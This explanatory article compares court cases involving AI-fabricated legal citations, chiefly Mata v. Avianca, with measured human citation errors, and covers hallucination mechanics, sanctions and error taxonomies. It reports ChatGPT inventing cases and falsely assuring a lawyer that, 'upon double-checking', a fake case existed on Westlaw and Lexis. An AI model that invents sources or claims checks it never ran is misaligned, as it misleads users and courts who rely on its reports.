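# Fabricated AI legal citations compared with human citation error

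## How legal citations work and how a language model invents one

On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 over a brief that relied on court decisions the chatbot ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was a personal-injury suit in the federal trial court in Manhattan, and it was the first high-profile case of its kind in the US federal courts. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. False content that such a program presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Courts in many countries have since found the same problem in other filings, some by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. But lawyers were misquoting their sources and getting citation numbers wrong long before 2023, so we can't tell from the new cases alone how much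 has changed.

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on claims arising from international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases to support the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. His first prompt returned general statements and no cases, but ChatGPT gave him cases when he asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases. "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases," he later told the court, as Neumeister (2023) reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, had signed and filed the brief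 on March 1 after reading it for style.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court also searched for them without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a woman's wrongful death claim and turns into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight to New York. It lists three real federal judges as its panel. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until May 25.

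Later accounts differ on how many cases were fake, largely because the order contains several counts. Castel demanded copies of nine decisions. Avianca's lawyers had listed seven that they could not find. The sanctioned lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had invented six, which is the correct count of wholly invented decisions in the brief. One more, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, "does not exist as cited". The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996, on another question, but the citation in the brief leads to a dispute involving the Miccosukee Tribe. Elrod (2026), in the Fifth Circuit appeals ruling *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, put the number of nonexistent cases at seven, which fits the six plus *Zicherman*. Nine is only the number of decisions the court asked to see. None of these totals includes the four other nonexistent decisions cited in the fake *Varghese*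 opinion.

Castel punished the lawyers for bad faith, not for using ChatGPT. He saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", and wrote that if the lawyers had owned up in March or April, "the record now would look quite different". LoDuca had not read any of the cases he cited, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and had lied about a vacation to gain time. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel considered sloppy research alone unreasonable, but not bad faith. Besides paying the $5,000, the lawyers had to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion.

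### The parts of a citation, and who checks them

US courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. So a lawyer who wants a judge to accept a rule of law cites a court that has already applied it. Martin (2013) writes in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* that a citation should identify the document, let readers find it in whatever source they have, and help them decide whether it is worth looking up. The Claremont Colleges Library adds that a citation indicates how much weight an authority carries and shows that the writer has done careful research. A fabricated citation gives a false impression of that research.

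One of the real citations in the *Mata* order is *Storey v. Cello Holdings*, 347 F.3d 370, 391 (2d Cir. 2003), with the party's name slightly shortened here. Its parts are as follows.

| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Storey v. Cello Holdings* | The parties |
| Volume | 347 | Volume number within the series |
| Reporter | F.3d | The series: Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts |
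| First page | 370 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 391 | The exact page that supports the writer's point |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which sits above the court that heard *Mata* |
| Year | 2003 | Date of the decision |

A reader can find a decision from its volume, reporter and first page alone. The name, court and year are partly redundant, but they help the reader notice when a citation leads to the wrong case. ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). That volume and page exist, but the page falls in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. A lawyer who mistyped one digit of a genuine citation could also send the reader to an unrelated case, and only a further search by party name would show whether the citation was mistyped or the case was invented.

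Whoever writes the brief is responsible for checking its citations first, followed by a supervisor or whichever lawyer signs it. Opposing counsel, who have the strongest motive to look, come next, then the judge's law clerks (lawyers who do research for a judge) and the judge. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes the work as still largely manual and observes that when filers skip it, the burden shifts to everyone after them. This happened in *Mata*, where Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's research service, LoDuca confirmed none, and opposing counsel found the problem.

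Most US lawyers check citations in Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases. Free alternatives include Google Scholar, Justia, FindLaw and CourtListener, which a nonprofit runs. Schwartz knew that such free sites existed. Lawyers also use citators (Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw), which list the later decisions citing a case and warn if a court has since overturned it. Their results differ slightly. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Shepard's showed 289 citations of *Mata* by other courts and KeyCite showed 265. A decision can also exist and be good law without supporting the sentence that cites it. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a database lookup can often expose a fabricated case, but catching a misdescribed real one requires comparing the decision with the claim.

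### Why a text predictor produces citations to nothing

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, given the text so far, and selects one. No step looks up a case. Legal writing contains vast numbers of citations in the same format, so the model learns the format very well: two parties, a number, "F.3d", another number, and a court and year in parentheses. But a particular pair of parties may appear with its pair of numbers only a handful of times in all the training text. After "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*," a number is nearly certain to come next, but many different numbers are plausible, and the model outputs one of them.

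Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this into mathematics. They imagine a sorting test, half valid statements and half random errors, in which a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side of the bound is how often the model generates errors. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which tends to be small after the first stage of training. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones well, and the bound allows a low error rate. But birthdays follow no pattern, and if a fifth of those in the training text appear there exactly once, the result predicts that the model will get at least a fifth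 of birthdays wrong after that first stage. Reporter numbers seem much more like birthdays than spelling, because the parties' names don't indicate whether a case is in volume 924 or 925, and each correct citation has an enormous number of similar but incorrect alternatives.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

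Experiments on academic references show that a language model can get a citation's form right and its facts wrong. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on computer science papers and found that the model reproduced a paper's details almost word for word once the paper had about 1,000 citations, but invented details among less-cited papers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models generate 108,000 references in eight citation styles. The style made no measurable difference to accuracy. The models got authors, titles, venues and years wrong at different rates, authors most often, so a reference could pair a real title with the wrong people. These models were modest in size and worked from memory, so their error rates are a poor guide to legal research with current tools. But it should still hold for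 legal citations that a well-formed reference is no evidence of a true one, and that a reference can mix real and false parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also reports such mixing, from earlier studies that found real authors attached to fictitious titles. The fabricated *Varghese* opinion similarly named a panel of real judges.

Models sometimes decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in one Claude model. A circuit that produces "I can't answer" is on by default, and signals that a name is familiar switch it off. If the name is familiar but the model holds no further facts about it, the refusal can still switch off, and the model then invents an answer. Anthropic studied people's names. A prompt full of well-known airlines and treaties might have the same effect, though that is a guess.

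The request also matters. Schwartz asked for cases supporting a particular conclusion, whether or not any existed. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested a similar situation by giving models excerpts from US opinions and asking which of several holdings a cited case stood for. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the correct holding and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger systems may do better.

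Asking the model to confirm its own answer doesn't solve the problem. Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT replied that, "upon double-checking", the case existed and was on Westlaw and Lexis. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023) that the chatbot had no way to double-check anything. Its reply was another probable continuation of the text, since people asked "are you sure?" commonly say they have checked.

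This explanation does not imply any particular error rate. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, measured how often models citing statutes from memory named a law or section that does not exist. The rate was at or near zero for the 13 proprietary models, while several small open models invented around a fifth of their citations. Statutes are a much smaller body of text than case law and are repeated more often, so the result fits the frequency explanation. It does not show that the models that did well here would be reliable when citing obscure decisions.

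### What retrieval changes

Many legal tools now add retrieval. Before the model answers, software searches a database and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt. The model can then copy real names and numbers, and the user can open the sources and read them. This reduces errors, but the model still generates the final text. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt or invent details while processing the search results.

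Retrieval less easily prevents a subtler fault, in which the cited authority is real but doesn't fully support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule is real and on topic, but the answer is too broad because parties get 60 days in civil cases involving the federal government. Demir cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That figure includes all kinds of incorrect and badly supported answers, so it doesn't measure how often these tools invent cases. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Judge Elrod has observed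 that the problem now often involves false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than fake cases.

### Rule 11 and the sanctions

US federal law holds the person who files a brief responsible for it, whatever software drafted it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction no heavier than deterrence requires. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, compulsory training, striking the paper, a fine, payment of the opponent's legal fees, and referral to disciplinary authorities. Judges can also use their inherent power to punish abuse of the court, which Castel named as an alternative ground. The level of fault required depends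 on who raises the violation. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. If the judge acts unprompted, as in *Mata*, the Second Circuit requires bad faith. Under *Storey* (page 391), a merely incorrect statement of law does not violate the rule's requirement of legal support. Sanction counts therefore include only misconduct that somebody noticed and a judge thought worth punishing, and the number of wrong citations in court papers must be far larger.

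Castel called the fake cases an unprecedented circumstance, but his order also cites two earlier admonishments of lawyers. In 1993, a judge of the same court admonished a lawyer for failing to disclose that a higher court had vacated the only decision he relied on. In 2013, the Second Circuit admonished another for using ellipses to change what a court had held. Neither court imposed a sanction. Liu and colleagues write that fabricated citations existed before language models but were rare, and they point to one from Puerto Rico in 2009, though a single example cannot show how rare they were. It is unclear whether language models brought a new kind of error into court, produced more of an old one, or made judges and opponents look harder for existing errors.

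## Sorting citation errors so that like is compared with like

Whether language models brought a new kind of error into court depends on which errors count as the same kind. If a single total included both citations with wrong digits and citations to invented cases, it would not show how the number of either had changed. There is no standard way to classify citation errors. UNC Law Library wrote in June 2026 that a taxonomy "continues to evade us", and that courts mostly recognize fake cases, fake quotations and a looser group of inaccuracies.

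### Five types, and two older faults

Liu and colleagues derived a more detailed scheme from court cases about AI-made citations. It has five types:

- A nonexistent citation matches no real decision.
- A case-name mismatch joins the name of one real decision to the reporter number of another.
- An incorrect pincite leads to the right case but to a page that doesn't support the quotation or the point.
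- A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the decision does not contain.
- Misrepresented authority is a real decision, correctly cited, that does not support the claim.

A single citation can have several of these faults. Some of the types have better evidence behind them than others. For misrepresented authority, Liu and colleagues point to a lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that the decision doesn't discuss. The judge in that lawyer's case, *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), found invented quotations and misdescribed cases throughout the lawyer's brief, and more of both in the reply. But their example of an incorrect pincite is a filing that gave no page numbers, so it doesn't show a court objecting to a wrong one.

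Because the scheme grew out of AI cases, it omits two faults that lawyers committed long before AI. One is citing a real decision that did hold what the brief claims but has since been overruled. The other is leaving out adverse authority. US professional rules require lawyers to disclose binding decisions that they know to be directly against their client, if the opponent hasn't cited them. A brief that omits such a decision may contain no incorrect citations.

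Models cite overruled law too. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer had ChatGPT write two motions. One of them cited a nonexistent case, a real case about a different rule, a decision that the issuing court had later vacated, and another that the appeals court had rejected on the point at issue. In a different case, the same court objected to authorities from "inapposite jurisdictions", meaning courts whose decisions had no bearing on the dispute. That fault doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types or the two additions, though misrepresented authority comes closest.

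The table lists plausible causes of each type of error. The same citation could often have resulted from a cause in either column.

| Type | How a person produces it | How a model produces it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Garbles a real citation, copies a bad one or, rarely, invents a case | Generates a plausible name and number with no case behind them | A lookup by name and number |
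| Case-name mismatch | Mistypes the volume, or pastes one case's number after another's name | Combines pieces of different real citations | A lookup that compares name with number |
| Incorrect pincite | Misses a page break, or uses another reporter's page numbers | Generates a plausible page | The opinion, with the reporter's page breaks |
| Misquotation | Retypes from memory, or mistakes a note for a quotation | Puts a paraphrase in quotation marks | The text of the opinion |
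| Misrepresented authority | Misreads the case, trusts a summary or stretches the holding | Attaches a familiar case to the conclusion the user wants | The text and legal judgement |
| Overruled law | Reuses an old brief without running a citator | Repeats a rule that is common in older training text | A citator, then legal judgement about what the later ruling changed |
| Omitted adverse authority | Misses the decision or hides it | Supplies only supporting cases when asked for support | New research and legal judgement |

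In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mainly distinguish the two types of citation error that a database lookup can expose from the three that require reading the opinion. Free databases are incomplete, so a failed lookup in one is a reason to check further. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 citations that the researchers extracted from federal appeal briefs, mostly citations that use Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

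### How other lists divide the same errors

The scholar Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, which uses four main headings: fabricated, false quotes, misrepresented, and outdated advice, which includes overturned case law. He also records whether the problem lay in case law, another legal rule, or an exhibit or submission. His scheme covers the overruled decisions that Liu and colleagues omit, but it has no heading for wrong pincites or name mismatches. With a few exceptions, the database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. It therefore excludes a lawyer's ordinary typing errors, and its counts cannot provide a baseline for human error.

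Lexis has begun labelling suspected hallucinations in the opinions it publishes. According to UNC Law Library, it plans to use four descriptions: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation and a fictional holding. The second differs from a case-name mismatch as Liu and colleagues define it, because in their definition the name is real too. For example, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) looked up *Reagan v. Investors Mtg. Co.*, 977 P.2d 299, found that the number led to *State v. Maier*, a Montana decision, and concluded that *Reagan* does not exist. Under Lexis's labels this would be a fictional name on a real citation, but it does not exactly fit either half of Liu and colleagues' mismatch category.

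Searching by name first settles most of these disputes. If no decision of that name fits, the citation is nonexistent, even if its number leads to a real decision. If the name and the number lead to two different real decisions, the citation is a mismatch. By this test, *Reagan* and *Varghese*, the invented case in *Mata*, both count as nonexistent.

### Following an error back to its source

These types describe what is wrong with a citation, and errors with very different origins can belong to the same type. The traceability test is whether a checker can trace the error back to the real source the writer had in mind. The checker searches separately for the name, the number, the court and year, or a distinctive phrase from the quotation, looking for a real decision that one or two ordinary slips would turn into the citation in the brief. That decision should also support the brief's point,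 since otherwise the resemblance may be chance.

Judges already do something like this. The *Bunce* court reported that it could find no "reasonably detectable typographical error" behind its two missing cases. Baylson (2025), in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, also searched for a plausible typing error before sanctioning a lawyer. Baylson's own opinion contains a traceable error. It cites a 1948 Pennsylvania decision, *Kratz v. American Stores*, as 59 A.3d 138, although it places volume 55 of that series in 2012. The decision is at 59 A.2d 138, so only the series is wrong.

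The first of four examples for the test comes from a brief in *Abbey v. United States*, one of a set filed before 2022. The brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston*, 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001), but the correct volume is 276; someone typed a 1 instead of a 7. Page 659 of volume 216 belongs to a different case, so the error type is a case-name mismatch. The citation is still clearly traceable, because a search for *Vela* finds the decision, and its page, court and year match.

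"Tinch" is also a case-name mismatch, but here the test fails. In *Bevins* the lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, No. 1712 EDA 2018, 2019 WL 1396975, as a 2019 Pennsylvania appeal decision. The name belongs to a 1997 North Carolina case, the docket number to an unrelated criminal appeal, and the Westlaw number to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York. The lawyer said he had meant to cite *Ford v. Jeffries* but was tired during his last proofreading and failed to replace "the wrong cite". That could explain why *Ford* was missing, but not where *Tinch* came from, because the two citations have nothing in common. Baylson was unconvinced and thought the citation looked like an AI hallucination assembled from parts of real cases. The lawyer never said whether he had used AI. The error should be coded as untraceable, with the producer unconfirmed.

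Liu and colleagues give no reporter number or court for "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a nonexistent citation from a self-represented plaintiff's filing in Nevada. The name might be a muddled combination of two Supreme Court cases, *Graham v. Richardson* (1971) and *Committee for Public Education v. Nyquist* (1973). But there are so many famous cases that a searcher could find possible sources like these for almost any pair of names. Without evidence that either case would have helped the plaintiff, "untraceable" is the better coding.

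The fourth example is a misquotation. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) a quotation about judges' "inherent power to police themselves" and about sanctioning litigants who act in bad faith. Liu and colleagues report that the words are not in the decision, but they took the example from the opposing party's brief, which is weaker evidence than a court's finding. The Supreme Court did refer there to "a court's inherent power to police itself", and the case was about punishing bad faith, so the quotation has a traceable source. Either a model or a person working from notes could have produced the new wording. In one of the pre-2022 briefs, the Supreme Court's "so abstract and sweeping" became "so theoretical and broad". This closely resembles the synonym swaps the researchers planted in other excerpts, but they list it among the errors they found in the original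 briefs.

The *Chambers* example shows a general limit of the test. It can identify the real source behind an error, but not whether a person or a model made the error, since a model can get one digit of a real citation wrong and a dishonest lawyer can invent a case. In its basic form, the test is nearly useless for misrepresented authority, because the citation already names the real source. The checker must instead look for a passage in the decision that could have suggested the claim. In *Bunce*, the court found nothing in *Degen v. United States* that reasonably supported what the lawyer said about it.

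How an error is classified can also depend on how hard the checker looks. Liu and colleagues could not locate "Ellis v. State, 353 S.E.2 19" or "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)" on Westlaw, but they weren't confident that the cases didn't exist and marked both as optional errors. Each citation looks like it is missing a character or two, the first from "S.E.2d" and the second from "F. Supp. 2d". A patient checker would probably record both as typing errors, but a strict one would record them as cases that nobody could find.

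Copied errors are even harder to classify. Charlotin lists *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case. The court traced the mistake to the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, found it inadvertent and refused sanctions. A fair coding would record both that the error can be traced to a real publication and that the cited case does not exist. It would also mark citations like *Ellis* "undetermined", a third possible result of the test, until someone has finished the search.

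### Choosing what to count

A comparison also needs a consistent unit for counting errors. *Colorado Lawyer* (2025) reported that attorneys for the businessman Mike Lindell filed one brief with nearly 30 defective citations, and the judge fined two of them $3,000 each. That incident can be counted as nearly 30 citations, one filing, one sanctions decision or two lawyers. In *Bevins*, the lawyer cited two cases that don't exist as cited, but one of them, *Tinch*, appeared in two briefs, so a count of appearances gives three.

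Coding rules can change a total even after the unit is fixed. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, while the summary beside it describes at least six nonexistent decisions. The six in the brief plus the four cited inside the fake *Varghese* opinion would make ten, but the entry does not show how the ten were counted. An invented case usually has an invented holding too, and coders must decide whether that is one error or two. To compare error rates, it seems best to count each citation once, under the first check it fails, and to record any further errors separately.

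The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose a researcher checks 100 older briefs and 100 AI-assisted ones, each with 50 citations. In the older group, 40 briefs by 40 different lawyers have one mistyped citation each. In the AI-assisted group, five briefs have 20 fabricated citations each, and two lawyers wrote all five. Judges ignore the typing errors and write decisions about four of the AI-assisted briefs. These invented numbers follow the pattern of the cases above.

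| Unit | Older briefs | AI-assisted briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Citations with an error | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) |
| Filings with at least one error | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Lawyers responsible | 40 | 2 |
| Court decisions about the errors | 0 | 4 |

The AI-assisted briefs are two and a half times as bad when errors are counted by citation, but eight times better when they are counted by filing. A count by court decision includes none of the older errors. Counting only fabricated citations changes the first row to 0 against 100.

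Filing length also distorts counts of filings with errors. If each citation has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, a filing with *n* citations has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 10% for a filing with 10 citations and 63% for one with 100. Most of the appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected had up to 200 citations, and the longest had more than 1,000. A long brief by a careful lawyer could easily be more likely to contain an error than a two-page motion by a careless litigant.

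Error rates should therefore be calculated per citation, with each type of error counted separately, while studies of sanctions can sensibly count court decisions or lawyers. The public totals mostly count decisions, and they differ. In early June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States. None of the three totals comes with a count of filings checked and found clean, so they can't be converted into error rates.

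## Measuring how often people miscited before language models

The closest thing to a count of both correct and incorrect citations in legal filings from before language models comes from a study of whether AI systems could catch bad citations. Liu and colleagues needed briefs with good citations for the study, so they downloaded 323 briefs filed in the 13 federal appeals courts between January 2012 and December 2021, early enough that AI was unlikely to have written any of them. They dropped the briefs with more than 200 citations, cut the rest into short excerpts, kept 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The resulting dataset, LePhantomCite, also contains 300 statements of holdings that models wrote for an earlier study, which can't be used to measure human error.

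At first the researchers assumed that every error in the brief excerpts was one they had planted. They gave excerpts to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which could search case databases and the web and read opinions over many steps. They scored anything it flagged that they hadn't planted as a false alarm. They later rechecked its false alarms about nonexistent citations, case-name mismatches and misquotations, and found 17 instances where the agent was right and whoever wrote the brief had made a mistake.

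### Seventeen slips and 22 doubtful items

| Slip | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled party name | 7 | *Plyer v. Doe* for *Plyler v. Doe* |
| Wrong volume | 3 | 624 F.3d for 642 F.3d |
| Wrong page | 2 | 409 U.S. at 67 for 409 U.S. at 68 |
| Altered wording in a quotation | 5 | "vesting authority" for "vesting of authority" |

The 17 slips come from 13 cases. All are small, and a reader could trace each one to the source the writer meant. Some of the altered wordings hardly count as errors. In one, the writer only left out the square brackets that mark a change to a quoted word. If "so theoretical and broad" was one of the swaps the researchers planted, the count is 16.

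Liu and colleagues kept a second list of 22 items that they couldn't classify with confidence. Fifteen are possible misquotations, and some of the 22 are differences of style, such as "fact checking" against "factchecking". Three matter more because the researchers could not find the cited case on Westlaw, so it might have been invented.

Two of the three, the citations that seemed to be missing a character or two, refer to real cases. The Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Ellis v. State* (Clarke, 1987) begins at 353 S.E.2d 19, not "353 S.E.2 19". A federal appeals opinion (Selya, 2015) cites a Rhode Island decision involving the insurer Western Reserve Life at 715 F. Supp. 2d 270. The brief that cited "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)" came from litigation involving the same insurer, so its writer almost certainly meant that decision and dropped the "2d".

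The third citation, "135 S. Ct. 940 (2013)", remains undetermined. Volume 135 of the Supreme Court Reporter covers the term that began in October 2014, so the volume and the year cannot both be right. A wrong digit seems the most likely explanation, but this is a guess because the intended case is unknown.

### From 17 slips to a rate

The rate depends on how many citations the agent read. Liu and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a test set of 390 items, 30% of the dataset, so the false alarms they reviewed most likely came from that set, although they don't say so outright when describing the review. The full dataset has 4,499 citation instances. Without the 300 model-written items, about 4,200 remain in the excerpts from briefs, and 30% of those is about 1,260. Seventeen slips in 1,260 citations is 1.3%. If the agent read all 1,000 excerpts, the rate is 0.4%.

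Adding the two real cases with missing characters barely changes these figures. Counting all 22 doubtful items as errors would raise them to 3.1% and 0.9%. The downloaded briefs averaged roughly 87 citations each. If errors are independent, a brief of that length has a 69% chance of containing at least one error at the 1.3% rate and a 30% chance at the 0.4% rate.

The true rate of human error in these briefs must be higher, because the researchers checked only what the agent flagged. The agent hit its 30-step limit in about a third of the excerpts, leaving some citations unchecked. It found all or nearly all of the planted name mismatches, but in those the researchers had substituted a different case altogether. A missing letter in *Plyler* is much easier to overlook, particularly because a database lookup by volume and page would still succeed. The planted errors could also hide human ones.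 By the dataset's totals, the researchers altered about 850 of the 4,200 citations, and if an alteration always hid any human error in the same citation, the 1.3% would become 1.7%.

The list of human slips also omits whole types of error. The review was not meant to cover wrong pincites, and the two wrong pages on the list seem to be there because the agent mistook them for another kind of error. The agent was also poor at finding wrong pincites. Liu and colleagues reported in the May 2026 version of the paper that it caught 18% of the planted ones, and in a later version that it caught 53%. Both versions list the same 17 human slips. The researchers also did not review alarms about misrepresented authority, which seems to be the error a careless or overeager lawyer is most likely to commit. The test did not cover overruled cases or omitted adverse decisions.

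Liu and colleagues picked briefs from federal appeals because they expected high-quality citations there. Trial court motions, often written in days, probably contain more errors, and filings by self-represented litigants probably contain more still, but this sample doesn't measure how many more. So 17 is a minimum for a few kinds of error in some of the better legal writing, and it would be a mistake to quote 1.3% as the human error rate.

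### What the briefs imply about invented cases

None of the 17 slips is an invented case. That fits the researchers' view, in their summary of the work, that hallucinated citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI, but supports it only weakly. If a share *p* of all citations were invented, the chance of finding none among 1,260 would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24%. The sample therefore makes a rate above 0.24% unlikely, but it can't rule out lower rates. At one invented case in every 420 citations, about one in five briefs of average length would contain one. Judges and opponents would probably have noticed, so the lack of complaints before 2023 is better evidence of rarity than this sample is. To get the limit below 0.1%, a checker would need about 3,000 citations with no invented case among them.

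The calculation also assumes that "135 S. Ct. 940" is a typing error and that the agent would have caught a fake. It caught every nonexistent citation the researchers planted, but those all used invented reporter series, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. *Varghese*, the case ChatGPT made up in *Mata*, had a plausible number in a real series. An invented decision with only a Westlaw number might have gone undetected, because the agent often couldn't determine whether decisions cited that way existed.

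### Real cases that a database does not contain

CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the citations in the downloaded briefs, or about 10%. Counting all of these as invented would give lawyers working before language models a fabrication rate of about 10%, higher than the 6.57% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 using both Westlaw and CourtListener.

AI checkers make this mistake. The test portion contained 132 citations that the researchers had left unaltered and that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 11% when running the Opus 4.8 model. The better systems searched other sources. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, CourtListener returned nothing, but GPT-5 searched the web and found a document from another federal case that cited the decision by the same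 number. A Google Scholar search then returned nothing, and GPT-5 sensibly did not reverse its finding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 unresolved. Claude Code tended to search for the opinion itself, which can show that a case exists without showing that its Westlaw number is right.

Liu and colleagues treat all 132 as correct because they hadn't changed them. That isn't quite safe, because their own list of slips shows that a human typing error can also make a lookup fail, as it did with *Ellis*. Most of the missing citations are presumably real decisions that the database doesn't cover, but nobody reports having checked each one.

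The agents also could not check the page numbers in some citations (pincites), because about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page markers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 found both quoted phrases in the Supreme Court's *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, so GPT-5 did not judge whether the pincite was right.

### The legal studies that exist, and those that don't

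No study published before 2023 appears to have checked every citation in a random sample of briefs and reported how many were wrong. There also seems to be no such study of law review articles or judicial opinions, and none that measured how often lawyers missed a binding precedent. Student editors at law reviews have checked footnotes for generations, so many of them must have seen the data needed to count errors in law review articles.

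Niedringhaus (2019), in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, reviewed Paul Hellyer's comparison of the accuracy of three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg's BCite. Hellyer examined 357 pairs of decisions in which the later one cited the earlier and at least one citator had labelled the treatment negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. All three contained some of the most serious errors, and their ranking on those was less clear. Hellyer concluded that a lawyer's results depend mainly on which citator the lawyer uses. Niedringhaus notes that one misidentified treatment can lead to errors about further cases.

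beSpacific's *Is it a “Good” Case?*, a short notice of the review, adds that all three citators agreed on a negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 pairs. It also gives Hellyer's name as "Heller", a slip that would fit comfortably among the seven misspelled names in the appeal briefs. In LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), another version of the review, the vendors' advertising stands beside the results. The slogan for Shepard's was "Shepardize® and be sure."

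Hellyer's sample contained only pairs with at least one negative label, so the one-third figure is not the chance that a citation in a brief was bad law. The sample left out the many citations with no negative history, and also any negative treatment that all three products had missed. Negative treatment can also mean only criticism, which doesn't stop a case from being good law. But the comparison shows that a lawyer in 2018 could run a citator, see no warning and still cite a case that a later court had undermined. Some overruled cases must have reached court this way, but the number is unknown.

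### Medical journals as a substitute

Medicine has measurements of miscitation that law lacks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical publications with the sources cited for them. The studies cover 32,074 such claims, published between 1984 and 2022. Medical researchers call each claim a "quotation" whether or not it repeats the source's words, so a "quotation error" is closest to misrepresented authority in law, not misquotation. They use "citation error" only for technical faults such as a misspelled author or a wrong page.

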